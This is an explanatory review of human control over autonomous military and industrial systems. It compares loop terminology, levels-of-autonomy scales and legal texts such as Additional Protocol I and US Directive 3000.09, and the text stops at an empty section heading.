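# Human control of AI systems when speed or scale demands autonomy: military command, weapons, logistics and production

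## What human control means and why autonomy limits it

Human control of an AI system means that people keep a say in what it does, whether by approving each action, watching it and stepping in, or setting limits beforehand. Armed forces and companies want this control, but they also buy AI systems largely because the systems can act faster than people or on more objects than people can follow. These two aims conflict, as the examples of a naval gun and a warehouse program show.

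Early in 2024 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, fired a cruise missile that came within about a mile of the US destroyer *Gravely* in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, quotes Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, who estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour, had roughly four seconds to go, and was brought down by a burst of two or three seconds. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact sheet, it searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires on targets by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. An officer cannot study the radar picture and weigh alternatives in four seconds.

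In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, the sheer number of instructions limits human control. A program tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment that covered 782,360 packages and 757 workers over two weeks in 2018, an average of about 2,300 packages an hour, day and night. Each packer packs one box at a time and can switch to a larger one, but a supervisor who wanted to check every instruction before it went out would have about a second and a half for each. A bad instruction here wastes cardboard and minutes, which is far less serious than the deaths a missed missile can cause, but still no single person can follow what the system is doing.

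### Autonomy, control and the words around them

Automation and autonomy are different, but not everyone distinguishes them in the same way. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, distinguishes them by whether a system follows fixed rules or makes choices. An automated system follows prescriptive rules without deviation, while an autonomous one can "independently compose and select among different courses of action" (quoted in the defence news outlet C4ISRNET, 2016) to reach its goals. The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes them by the system's surroundings. By his definition, a robot arm painting a car is automatic because it repeats a programmed sequence in an orderly place, while an autonomous robot adjusts to what its sensors pick up in an open one. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch adopted this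 definition in *Losing Humanity* (2012) and classed the Phalanx gun as automatic on that basis, but the Navy's fact sheet uses the word "autonomously" to describe the gun.

A broader definition of autonomy is more useful for questions of control. It is a system's capacity to choose and carry out actions after activation without a person deciding each one. The Phalanx has this capacity, however simple its rules may be. The packing program has half of it, since it chooses the box but a worker does the packing. As the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop*, autonomy in this sense is also distinct from AI, which is a technology that makes autonomy possible. A very capable AI system may only give advice, without acting on it.

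People often confuse control with related concepts, especially oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how managers and AI researchers use the two words and proposed distinguishing them by timing and purpose. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures, for example through a technician who can halt a robot. Oversight acts afterwards, or at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair them or discourage future ones, for example through an auditor who reads the robot's log.

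Others define the terms differently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe a human overseer as someone whom an organisation has prepared and placed to watch a running system and intervene, which Manheim and Homewood would mostly call control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from researchers in several disciplines, treats oversight as a deliberate layer of control and safety within a larger scheme of risk management, because oversight cannot deal with every risk. These differences matter in practice because a weekly audit might satisfy a law requiring "human oversight" under one definition, while another would require a staffed console. Even a simple case can be classified in more than one way. In Manheim and Homewood's example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end, the inspector provides oversight if considered separate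 from the line, but is part of the system's controls if the two are considered one system.

Judgment means weighing a particular case. People can exercise it without having control, for example when an analyst spots a mistake after the weapon has been launched. Someone who approves a list without reading it has control but isn't exercising judgment. Command is the authority to set aims and assign forces to them, along with responsibility for the outcome. DiNapoli quotes Frank Kendall, then US Air Force Secretary, on planned uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters, with the human pilot "calling plays" for the formation. That pilot would command every aircraft but control relatively few of their individual actions.

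### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of human control uses the image of a loop, a cycle of decision and action. DiNapoli traces it to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic popularised a three-part version for weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction. The US Air Force was already predicting a move from "in" to "on" the loop by 2012.

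The same positions exist outside war. A human is in the loop if the system acts only after a person approves the action, on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if nobody can approve or stop the individual action. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Ten-level scales of automation put approval and veto on neighbouring steps, but the two fail in opposite ways. The system does nothing if the person who must approve is distracted or overloaded, whereas it carries out every action if the person who can veto is distracted. Which failure is worse depends on whether a wrong action or a missed one is more dangerous.

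The boundaries between these labels are not firm. Human Rights Watch warned that a weapon may nominally have a person on the loop but be supervised so little that it is effectively out of the loop. Human Rights Watch (2013) also pointed out that the US Defense Department's directive counts supervised systems as autonomous weapons. The label depends, too, on which decisions the loop includes. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the management of speed and distance. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards even a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

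DiNapoli therefore wants the Pentagon to replace the loop terms with "meaningful human control", which means that a person has the information, time and power to change what the system does, and answers for the result. The loop terms are still useful for describing a person's position in relation to one specified decision, but not for judging whether the person is effective in that position.

### Why armies and companies hand over decisions

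Speed is the most familiar reason. The time budget of a decision is the time between detecting an event and the last moment when acting on it still helps. If a person cannot grasp the situation in that time, waiting for approval amounts to doing nothing. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article on the war in Ukraine, gives the example of the Octopus, a Ukrainian drone that destroys Russian drones in the air without a person approving each interception. The article argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approvals can lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than using a supervised system that fires within fractions of a second.

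Some of the time pressure is physical, and some comes from rivalry. In Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, the retired British general Rupert Jones describes command as a race in which an enemy who decides faster, even imperfectly, will probably gain momentum. Such a race is a weaker reason for autonomy than an incoming missile, because it rests on a guess about what the enemy will do and how much haste will harm them. Longer-range defences can also give people more time to decide. American warships had used them to stop earlier Houthi missiles, and Lendon reports that they engage at eight miles or more. A missile travelling at 600 miles an hour takes 48 seconds to cover eight miles.

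Coverage, the number of objects, places or decisions that a system must handle in a given period, is a separate problem. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, about one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still validate the targets and allocate the munitions. The difficulty is the number of targets, even if none is urgent. More analysts would help, whereas more officers on the bridge would not have helped the *Gravely* in the last four seconds. Where coverage is the obstacle, an organisation can regain some control by hiring more people, so how much it keeps depends partly on its budget.

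Losing communications can end human control even when the operator has plenty of time and only one machine to watch. Once jamming cuts the radio link, a drone either continues on its own or fails. According to *Human vs. Machine*, most systems in Ukraine keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy to navigate through jamming, guide the final approach or avoid collisions, rather than to pick targets.

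Armies often also cite danger and manpower as reasons for autonomy, but these are stronger arguments for remote control. The same article reports that Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025 while people steered them from safe places.

### Why people should keep a say

Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief, though mostly critical of human review, acknowledges that reviewers find mistakes the AI missed, including obvious ones that machines are bad at recognising. It adds that such mistakes are becoming rarer.

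The law of war also requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that no robot could do this, because distinguishing a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding intentions. Keith Dear, a Fujitsu manager on the same panel as Jones, disagrees. He argues that a machine can be tested on identification, necessity and proportionality just as a soldier is, and that if the machine does better, it becomes unethical not to delegate. Both positions depend on what machines will be able to do, so a fair comparison of machines and soldiers could in principle settle the disagreement for any given task.

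Such a comparison would not settle who is accountable. Human Rights Watch argued that if a weapon chose the target, it would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and that punishing the robot would make no sense. The second Cipher Brief article replies that responsibility then lies more heavily with those who decided what the system would be allowed to do. That seems right, but it implies only that accountability requires someone with real power over the system's behaviour, not that this person must be at the console when the weapon fires.

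The remaining reason for human oversight is that designers may not foresee every situation. Manheim and Homewood point out that a control system can manage without oversight only if its designers have formalised every relevant situation in which the limits must hold. Engineers routinely do this for fuel injection pumps, which work too fast for anyone to supervise. They cannot do it when the context changes or the range of possible actions is open, whether in a warehouse or on a warship, so it is useful to have a person who can recognise a new situation.

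### What "to the extent possible" asks

"Human control to the extent possible" means that people should keep as much say over a system as time, numbers and communications allow. The phrase covers three questions that need separate answers.

Whether a person can decide in time depends on the person and the decision. An Alibaba packer has time to reject a box, but the packer's supervisor could not vet them all. Human Rights Watch quotes the writer Peter W. Singer as saying that operators of C-RAM, the land-based version of the Phalanx, had half a second to override the machine and that few were willing to challenge it.

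A person may have plenty of time to review a machine's decision and still not improve the result. According to the second Cipher Brief article, reviewers lose much of their purpose unless they redo the machine's work, but redoing it defeats much of the purpose of having the machine. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, speaking on the panel that Computer Weekly covered, linked automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, to time pressure. She said people are more likely to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it. A reviewer who merely signs off adds delay without reducing the risk. The fair test therefore compares results with the person against results from the machine alone, and counts the delay as a disadvantage.

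If neither answer is yes, can people exercise control in advance, by limiting where, when, for how long and against what the system may act? Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory" control and give the example of a car's emergency brake. A driver can't correct the brake while it is acting, but someone can set its sensitivity or triggering distance beforehand. For this to count as control rather than design, they say, people must be able to inspect how the system behaved and revise the settings. Manheim and Homewood think that control in advance can be harder to ensure than having a person review each output, but that it is sometimes the only workable option because of speed or the cost of human involvement. Its weakness is that, unlike with the fuel pump, whoever sets the limits has to guess what conditions the system will face.

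The evidence on these questions is of very different kinds. Classifications and legal texts establish what a term or rule requires, but not whether anyone can meet the requirement. Philosophical argument can work out what kind of control a person needs to be responsible, if its premises are accepted. Calculation gives upper bounds on what operators can do. If there is too little time to act even on paper, training will not help, but a tired operator may still fail when there is enough. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, such as time pressure or the number of machines per person, but the volunteers usually have little at stake. Military trials use real officers and equipment against a simulated enemy. Combat records cover real enemies and consequences, but secrecy and small numbers limit what can be learned from them, and no engagement can be repeated with more or less human control.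 Field studies in warehouses and plants can come closest to a fair comparison, because a company can randomly assign thousands of orders to different procedures, as Alibaba did. It is much harder to say how far their results apply to decisions about military targets.

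## Scales that classify human oversight

The three loop positions leave out many differences in oversight. For example, a buyer is in the loop whether a program lists ten suppliers or only one, but has much less to decide when it lists one. Engineers have proposed finer scales since the 1970s, and armed forces and manufacturers now have their own versions.

### Ten levels, from advice to full automation

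The best-known scale comes from research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how people control remote vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. Many people then thought of a system as either automated or not, and the two engineers wanted to show what lay in between. Their original table ran to three pages, but most later writers use a condensed list:

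1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
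8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and does everything without involving the person.

People are in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Level 7 is harder to place, because a person who learns of an action afterwards can't stop it but may be able to stop the next one.

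At level 5, a robot arm that has picked out a valve to close waits for the operator's approval, and at level 6 it closes the valve unless the operator vetoes this in time. The difference also affects how quickly the operator must respond. Suppose the operator needs *t* seconds to understand the proposal and answer, and closing the valve helps only if it happens within *B* seconds. Approval works if *t* is no greater than *B*. A veto works only if *t* is no greater than *W*, the veto window, which the designer must set no longer than *B*. If *B* is ten seconds, *W* is four and *t* is six, approval would arrive in time but a veto would arrive two seconds late. The operator would be warned but unable to stop the arm, which would in practice be working at level 7.

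At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's original scale, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list allows only a restricted time for a veto, so level 6 now includes systems that give the person ample time to intervene and systems that give too little.

Some critics of autonomous weapons regard even human approval as too weak. ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has a similar scale for weapons. At level 3 a person approves a target chosen by the computer, and at level 4 a person has a short time to veto the attack. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* rejects both, because approval invites automation bias and a short veto period leaves no time for doubt. ARI, a US advocacy group on AI policy, instead proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. A fixed minimum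 removes the vagueness of level 6, but if it applied without exceptions, the *Gravely*'s gun could not have fired at a missile four seconds away.

### Separate levels for separate functions

A single number is also a poor description of a system that does several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) assigns a separate level of automation to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

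The meaning of a level depends on the function being automated. In gathering information, automation runs from low, with a radar that an operator points by hand, to high, with one that sweeps the sky and filters out birds. In analysis, the range might run from a plot of past positions to a prediction of where an aircraft will be in a minute. The ten-level list fits the choice of action best, since most of its levels describe who picks an option and who makes the final decision. In carrying out the action, the level depends on how much of the physical work the machine does.

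With four levels instead of one, designers can automate some functions heavily and leave others to people. Parasuraman and his co-authors meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work away. For example, an analyst whose software filters video judges the filter's selections and never sees what it discarded. Automation could be at level 1 for choosing an action, and the analyst would still depend on the machine for almost everything that goes into the choice.

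The same reasoning appears in work on weapons. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) considers a weapon that uses machine learning to detect and classify a target but leaves the decision to engage to an operator. Puscas would call some of the weapon's functions autonomous, but not the weapon as a whole. Annett and Giordano (2025), of the US National Defense University, make a similar distinction in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. They would give AI more latitude in collecting and classifying intelligence, but require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets.

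### Scales for plants and military commands

Industrial companies have mostly gone back to a single scale, borrowed from self-driving cars. *Autonomous systems* (Gamer and Isaksson, 2018) sets out six levels for the engineering company ABB. Level 0 has no autonomy, though it may include a lot of low-level automation. At level 1 the system assists, for example by showing a ship's crew what its radar and laser sensors detect. At level 2 the system takes over for a limited period when an operator asks. For example, an autopilot follows a set route while the captain remains fully responsible.

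From level 3 the system takes control in certain situations, and people confirm its proposed solutions or act as a fallback. For example, a robot drills holes in an underground mine, loads them with explosives and alerts a remote operator to anything exceptional. At level 4 the system has full control in certain situations and learns from its past actions. A ship might dock itself while the captain does no more than supervise. At level 5 the system operates fully autonomously in every situation, possibly with nobody present.

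Gamer and Isaksson draw their main boundary between levels 2 and 3. A person is in active control up to level 2 and has at most a passive role from level 3 upward. Level 3 does not fit this description well, because someone who must confirm a solution is still deciding whether it goes ahead. Level 3 also combines approval and fallback, which Sheridan and Verplank deliberately separated.

Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German network for digital manufacturing, published ABB's levels in 2019, and *The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2020) extended them to process plants. Other plant scales also run from 0 to 5, but their levels mean different things. *Achieving Autonomous Operations* (Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, 2024) presents one from WIB and NAMUR, two associations of companies that use process automation. At level 4 of this scale, selected units run by themselves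 between planned shutdowns, and at level 5 all units do. The scale measures how much of the plant runs unaided and for how long, rather than who makes the final decision.

Their worked example is a chemical plant that starts at level 2, where operators watch the process and step in when necessary. It reaches level 3 by adding controls that predict when the process will drift, and level 4 when the controls can also recognise start-up, normal running and shutdown and respond to each. To reach level 5, it must be able to keep running when important instruments fail, for example by switching to backup sensors. Each step removes a reason for calling an operator, so engineers can also use the scale as a list of what to build.

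Military commands have a different worry, which is what happens to the people as the machine does more. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, link five levels of autonomy to the human role, the risks and the engagement they think each level requires. In condensed form, their table reads:

| Level | What the system does | Human role | Main risks | Required engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
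| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the data | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes plans | Decides, relying partly on AI | Too few options, early bias | Question assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring | Set points for intervention and review |
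| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Diffuse responsibility | Built-in ethical limits, clear accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Strategic oversight, away from the moment of action | Escalation, unclear attribution and command | Testing before use, doctrine, institutional control |

The table is most useful for showing that problems begin at its lowest levels. A commander at level 2 still makes every decision, but the ranking of the options has already influenced which ones get attention. Annett and Giordano report that early AI systems for intelligence and surveillance narrowed the options people perceived before any human review began. This weakens their earlier argument for giving AI more latitude in intelligence work than in targeting.

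Annett and Giordano also argue that danger comes from weaker human engagement, not from autonomy as such. This is plausible, but their table can't support it, because human engagement weakens with every increase in autonomy and the two causes can't be separated. They give no measurements for the risks they list, so the table is best read as a set of hypotheses and precautions.

### Automation and control as two dimensions

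All of these scales arrange systems along a line, with the person giving up something at each step. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks this is a mistake. His *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts automation on one axis and human control on the other, so a system can have a lot of both. Cameras and lifts are highly automated, but the people who use them still think of themselves as operating the device. A surgical robot can give a surgeon finer control by making precise incisions in hard-to-reach places.

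Shneiderman's other three combinations are also useful for some purposes. Playing the piano involves high human control and little automation, because the point is to play it oneself. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. Airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons have high automation and low human control, because there is no time for a person to intervene. Shneiderman accepts this provided that people design them extremely carefully, test them extensively and monitor them in use.

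Both automation and human control can be excessive. Shneiderman's example of too much automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the designers left out of the user manual because they believed it could not fail. As a result, pilots had not been trained to override it. Too much human control allows people to make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. On some jets, for example, pilots can't engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground.

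The two-dimensional scheme works because automation and human control can apply to different decisions. A photographer chooses the subject and the moment while the camera sets the focus. For the focus alone, more automation still means less human control, since either the photographer or the camera makes the final decision. Shneiderman's argument is therefore strong against rating a whole system with one number, but much weaker against using levels for a single decision. The axes also have no units, so two people could reasonably place the same machine differently.

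### Two systems on six scales

A gun that defends an air base against drones and a program that orders stock for a supermarket show how much the choice of scale matters. The gun is modelled on naval guns that *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) describes. Operators switch these naval guns on and set limits for features such as speed and angle of approach. The guns then engage anything within those limits, including friendly targets. In this example, the drone gun displays each target for four seconds before firing, and an operator can stop it.

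The ordering program forecasts sales, learns from its past errors and shows the store manager an order at six in the evening. It sends the order to suppliers at six the next morning unless the manager changes it.

| Scale | Drone-defence gun | Stock-ordering program |
|---|---|---|
| Loop terms | On the loop | On the loop |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 6, with four seconds to veto | Level 6, with twelve hours to veto |
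| Parasuraman and colleagues | High for gathering and analysis, 6 for choice, high for action | High for gathering and analysis, 6 for choice, mixed for action: the program sends the order, but people deliver and shelve the goods |
| Gamer and Isaksson | Level 3: acts in certain situations, with a person as fallback | Level 4: acts in certain situations and learns from the results |
| Annett and Giordano | Level 4: selects and engages targets within a defined mission | Level 3: carries out a limited task under a manager's oversight |
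| Shneiderman | High automation, low human control | High automation, high human control |

Shneiderman himself put defensive weapons in the region of his scheme where the gun is placed here. The other placements are based only on the wording of the levels, and some are debatable. For example, the gun could be at ABB's level 4 if the operator's supervisory role counted for more than the absence of learning.

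Whether the gun or the supermarket program is more autonomous depends on the scale. Both are at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, although the gun's operator has four seconds to object and the supermarket manager has twelve hours. The program ranks higher on ABB's scale because it learns, and the gun ranks higher on the National Defense University's because it selects its own targets. Shneiderman's scheme captures the difference in human control, but a reader would need to know how long each person has to object to see why.

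The stakes do not affect any of these positions. If the program ordered medicines for a hospital instead of yoghurt for a supermarket, its levels would stay the same. Annett and Giordano list risks, but they link these to the level of autonomy rather than to what the system might destroy.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about these scales is that one label covers very different functions. ARC Advisory Group, the industrial consultancy whose levels WIB and NAMUR adapted, acknowledges a similar problem with plants, whose units and production lines are likely to be at different levels. One solution is to give each function its own level, as Parasuraman and colleagues did. Litjens and colleagues go further, with separate tables for managing equipment, processes and production, each divided into topics and subtopics. This is more accurate, but a busy official can no longer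 grasp the scale at once, which is the main attraction of having one.

Levels also change during use. The drone gun might need approval for every shot on a quiet day and fire by itself when thirty drones arrive together. One solution is to label each mode of operation rather than the machine. Annett and Giordano already treat levels as adjustable, with deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. But a drone attack on an air base is both risky and urgent, so their rule would call for deeper human involvement and more autonomy at once. Schraagen also notes that sudden transfers of control can surprise operators, and that people who have been out of the loop for a long time may have lost the skills to take over. A description of the gun's modes would therefore also have to state who may switch between them, and when.

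As with adaptive cruise control, a system's label depends on which loop people mean, and they often don't specify. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives the military example of the AMRAAM air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance, because the missile finds the target with its own radar and calculates the interception.

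The same ambiguity arises in industry. Isaksson and Gamer's *Autonomous systems – five years on* describes a start-up system for a Norwegian gas field that saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to ten hours. An operator who presses the start button is in the loop for the start-up as a whole, but no longer for the steps that used to need a click. Naming the decision before assigning the level helps, but people can still choose a decision that makes the system look well controlled.

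Level scales also tend to overlook the limits that people set beforehand. Puscas lists three ways to control a weapon: restricting its parameters, such as the type of target; restricting where people use it; and keeping a person involved while it operates. The ten levels cover only the third. Two guns could both be at level 6, even if one fires only at small, slow objects over an empty field and the other at anything that flies over a town. Schraagen addresses this by distinguishing platform autonomy, which is what the machine does after activation, from mission autonomy, which concerns what it should do and within which constraints. Schraagen assigns mission autonomy to people, often hundreds of them. This distinction accounts for control in advance, but having many people involved in planning doesn't prove that any of them set a sensible limit.

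The most official rejection of levels of autonomy came from the Defense Science Board, whose *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) called them "unproductive" as a scientific basis for a development roadmap, in a passage that Shneiderman quotes. In a briefing on the work, the board told the Defense Department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead.

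ClearanceJobs' *Unmanned systems missions uncoordinated hindered by design* (2012) lists the framework's three parts as cognitive echelon, mission timelines and trade-offs between human and machine. Echelon refers to the scope of control, which is much narrower for someone operating one vehicle than for a mission commander. The division of work can change from one phase of the mission timeline to the next. Designers following the framework would have to decide who does what, at which rank and in which phase, and state the drawbacks of each choice. Defense Department researchers were still presenting the framework in 2015 (Bornstein, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*).

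Sheridan's defence is that the levels were never meant to provide what the critics want. Sheridan's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* states that the 1978 report was not intended to guide system design. Shneiderman also quotes Sheridan's 2000 remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. This defence is fair for the original list, but it doesn't cover later scales that are offered as guides. Gamer and Isaksson, for instance, want companies to use levels to work out where they are and where they want to be, which is close to the roadmap use that the Board rejected. Their case is stronger in a mine or a chemical plant than the Pentagon's would be on a battlefield, because industrial sites are fenced off, their staff have safety training, and nobody is trying to deceive the sensors.

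Some researchers also doubt the psychology behind the scales. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the human-factors researcher David Kaber that models based on how people process information may not describe operators in complex, real systems, so that predictions do not match observations. They object mainly to using a level to predict how well a person will perform, which is a question for experiments.

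Kaber also rejects the idea that autonomy comes in levels. According to Schraagen, Kaber counts a system as autonomous only if it can survive in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. Kaber calls anything less automation and considers "semi-autonomous" a misnomer. Schraagen replies that this definition would exclude every current weapon, leaving armed forces with many "highly automated" systems that are just as lethal. The difference between levels 5 and 6 is more useful than Kaber's definition to an officer deciding whether the drone gun should wait for approval.

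## What laws and official policies require

Laws and official policies rarely specify whether a machine such as the drone gun must wait for approval. Most require human judgment, control or oversight in general terms, with a qualifier such as "appropriate" or "feasible" that lets the required amount vary with the circumstances. How much control people may give up for speed depends on that qualifier and on who interprets it.

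The main texts are a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, a US Defense Department directive, a British policy on military AI, a draft that governments are negotiating at the United Nations, and two European Union regulations.

| Text | Whom it binds | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | States that have ratified it | "everything feasible" |
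| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The US Defense Department | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| British policy on military AI (2022) | The UK Ministry of Defence | "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Draft at the UN weapons talks | Nobody so far | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | Makers of high-risk AI systems, but not armed forces | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" |
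| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Makers of machines for the EU market | Remote supervision that need not be continuous |

### "Feasible" precautions in the law of war

The legal duty closest to "to the extent possible" is the duty to take feasible precautions in Additional Protocol I. Article 57 of the treaty requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

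When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that "feasible" meant practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This definition allows for attackers who lack time, information or suitable weapons. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal called the obligation to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". It expected commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets, but left them some discretion over how to use their resources.

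Article 57 doesn't mention autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Little checking was feasible in the last four seconds the *Gravely* had to respond. An officer with a list of buildings to bomb next week has time to have each one checked, and only a shortage of analysts could prevent that. The treaty doesn't specify how many analysts an army must employ, or whether commanders may plead lack of time after adopting a system that proposes targets faster than their staff can check them. They probably can't rely entirely on that excuse, because Article 57 also covers the choice of methods, and they weren't short of time when they chose the system.

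The word "feasible" does not qualify some of the treaty's rules, such as the ban on attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Attackers must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But this second rule offers little protection when communications fail, because someone who has lost contact with the weapon cannot learn that the target is not military.

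The United States has never ratified the Protocol, although its military's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department has had a specific policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The latest public version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sorts weapons by what is left for the operator to decide:

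- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a chosen ship belongs here.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets once someone has activated it, without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but an operator can step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

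The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these categories to a human in, out of and on the loop. The match is loose for supervised weapons. Under the directive's definition, an operator who stops a gun after one wrong shot may still have acted in time if the damage so far was acceptable. A person with a veto at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 could have prevented that shot.

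The directive requires that all these weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, type of warfare or function. The choice of "judgment" rather than "control" also matters, because a commander can judge carefully whether to launch a weapon that cannot be recalled.

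The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop. It sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets. A Defense Department official nevertheless told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official may have been counting the decision to activate the weapon as part of the loop, but by that standard almost every weapon has a human in the loop.

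The directive's more specific requirements mostly concern control in advance. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or prompt the operator for further input. Testers must try it under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. Its displays must make clear to trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the machine will perform. Inspectors can check most of these requirements, but they could keep disagreeing about what level of judgment is appropriate.

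Three senior officials must also review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the weapons enter service. Among other things, they verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, though a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

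The directive exempts supervised weapons from this review if they defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for human approval, and a saturation attack involves more incoming threats than a crew can cover. The exemption therefore applies where speed and scale make human control hardest. These weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment and meet the testing requirements.

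The exemption applies only if the weapon is supervised and selects only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The *Gravely*'s use of its Phalanx gun qualifies, as does an anti-drone gun on an air base. A gun that selected and shot soldiers climbing the base's fence would not qualify, however urgent the situation. The restriction protects people less than it seems to, because an aircraft with a pilot in it also counts as equipment.

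Classifying a weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous can be difficult. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of drones sent to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. Under the directive, a formation is a specific target group and a model of tank is not, but the directive doesn't specify whether the drones may search for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the drones make part of the target selection but still count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

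A weapon's category can also depend on how an army uses it. According to Just Security, the Altius drones from the US company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company markets them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to engage each target, which makes them semi-autonomous in practice. The directive partly covers such cases, since a weapon intended to have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review even if its users normally choose the semi-autonomous one.

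The directive doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, such as a program that proposes a thousand targets a day to human officers, even though that program may influence more deaths than any single drone. Just Security suggests that this gap will grow as armies connect weapons, sensors and planning software, because the important choices may then happen outside the weapon.

### The order to rewrite the directive

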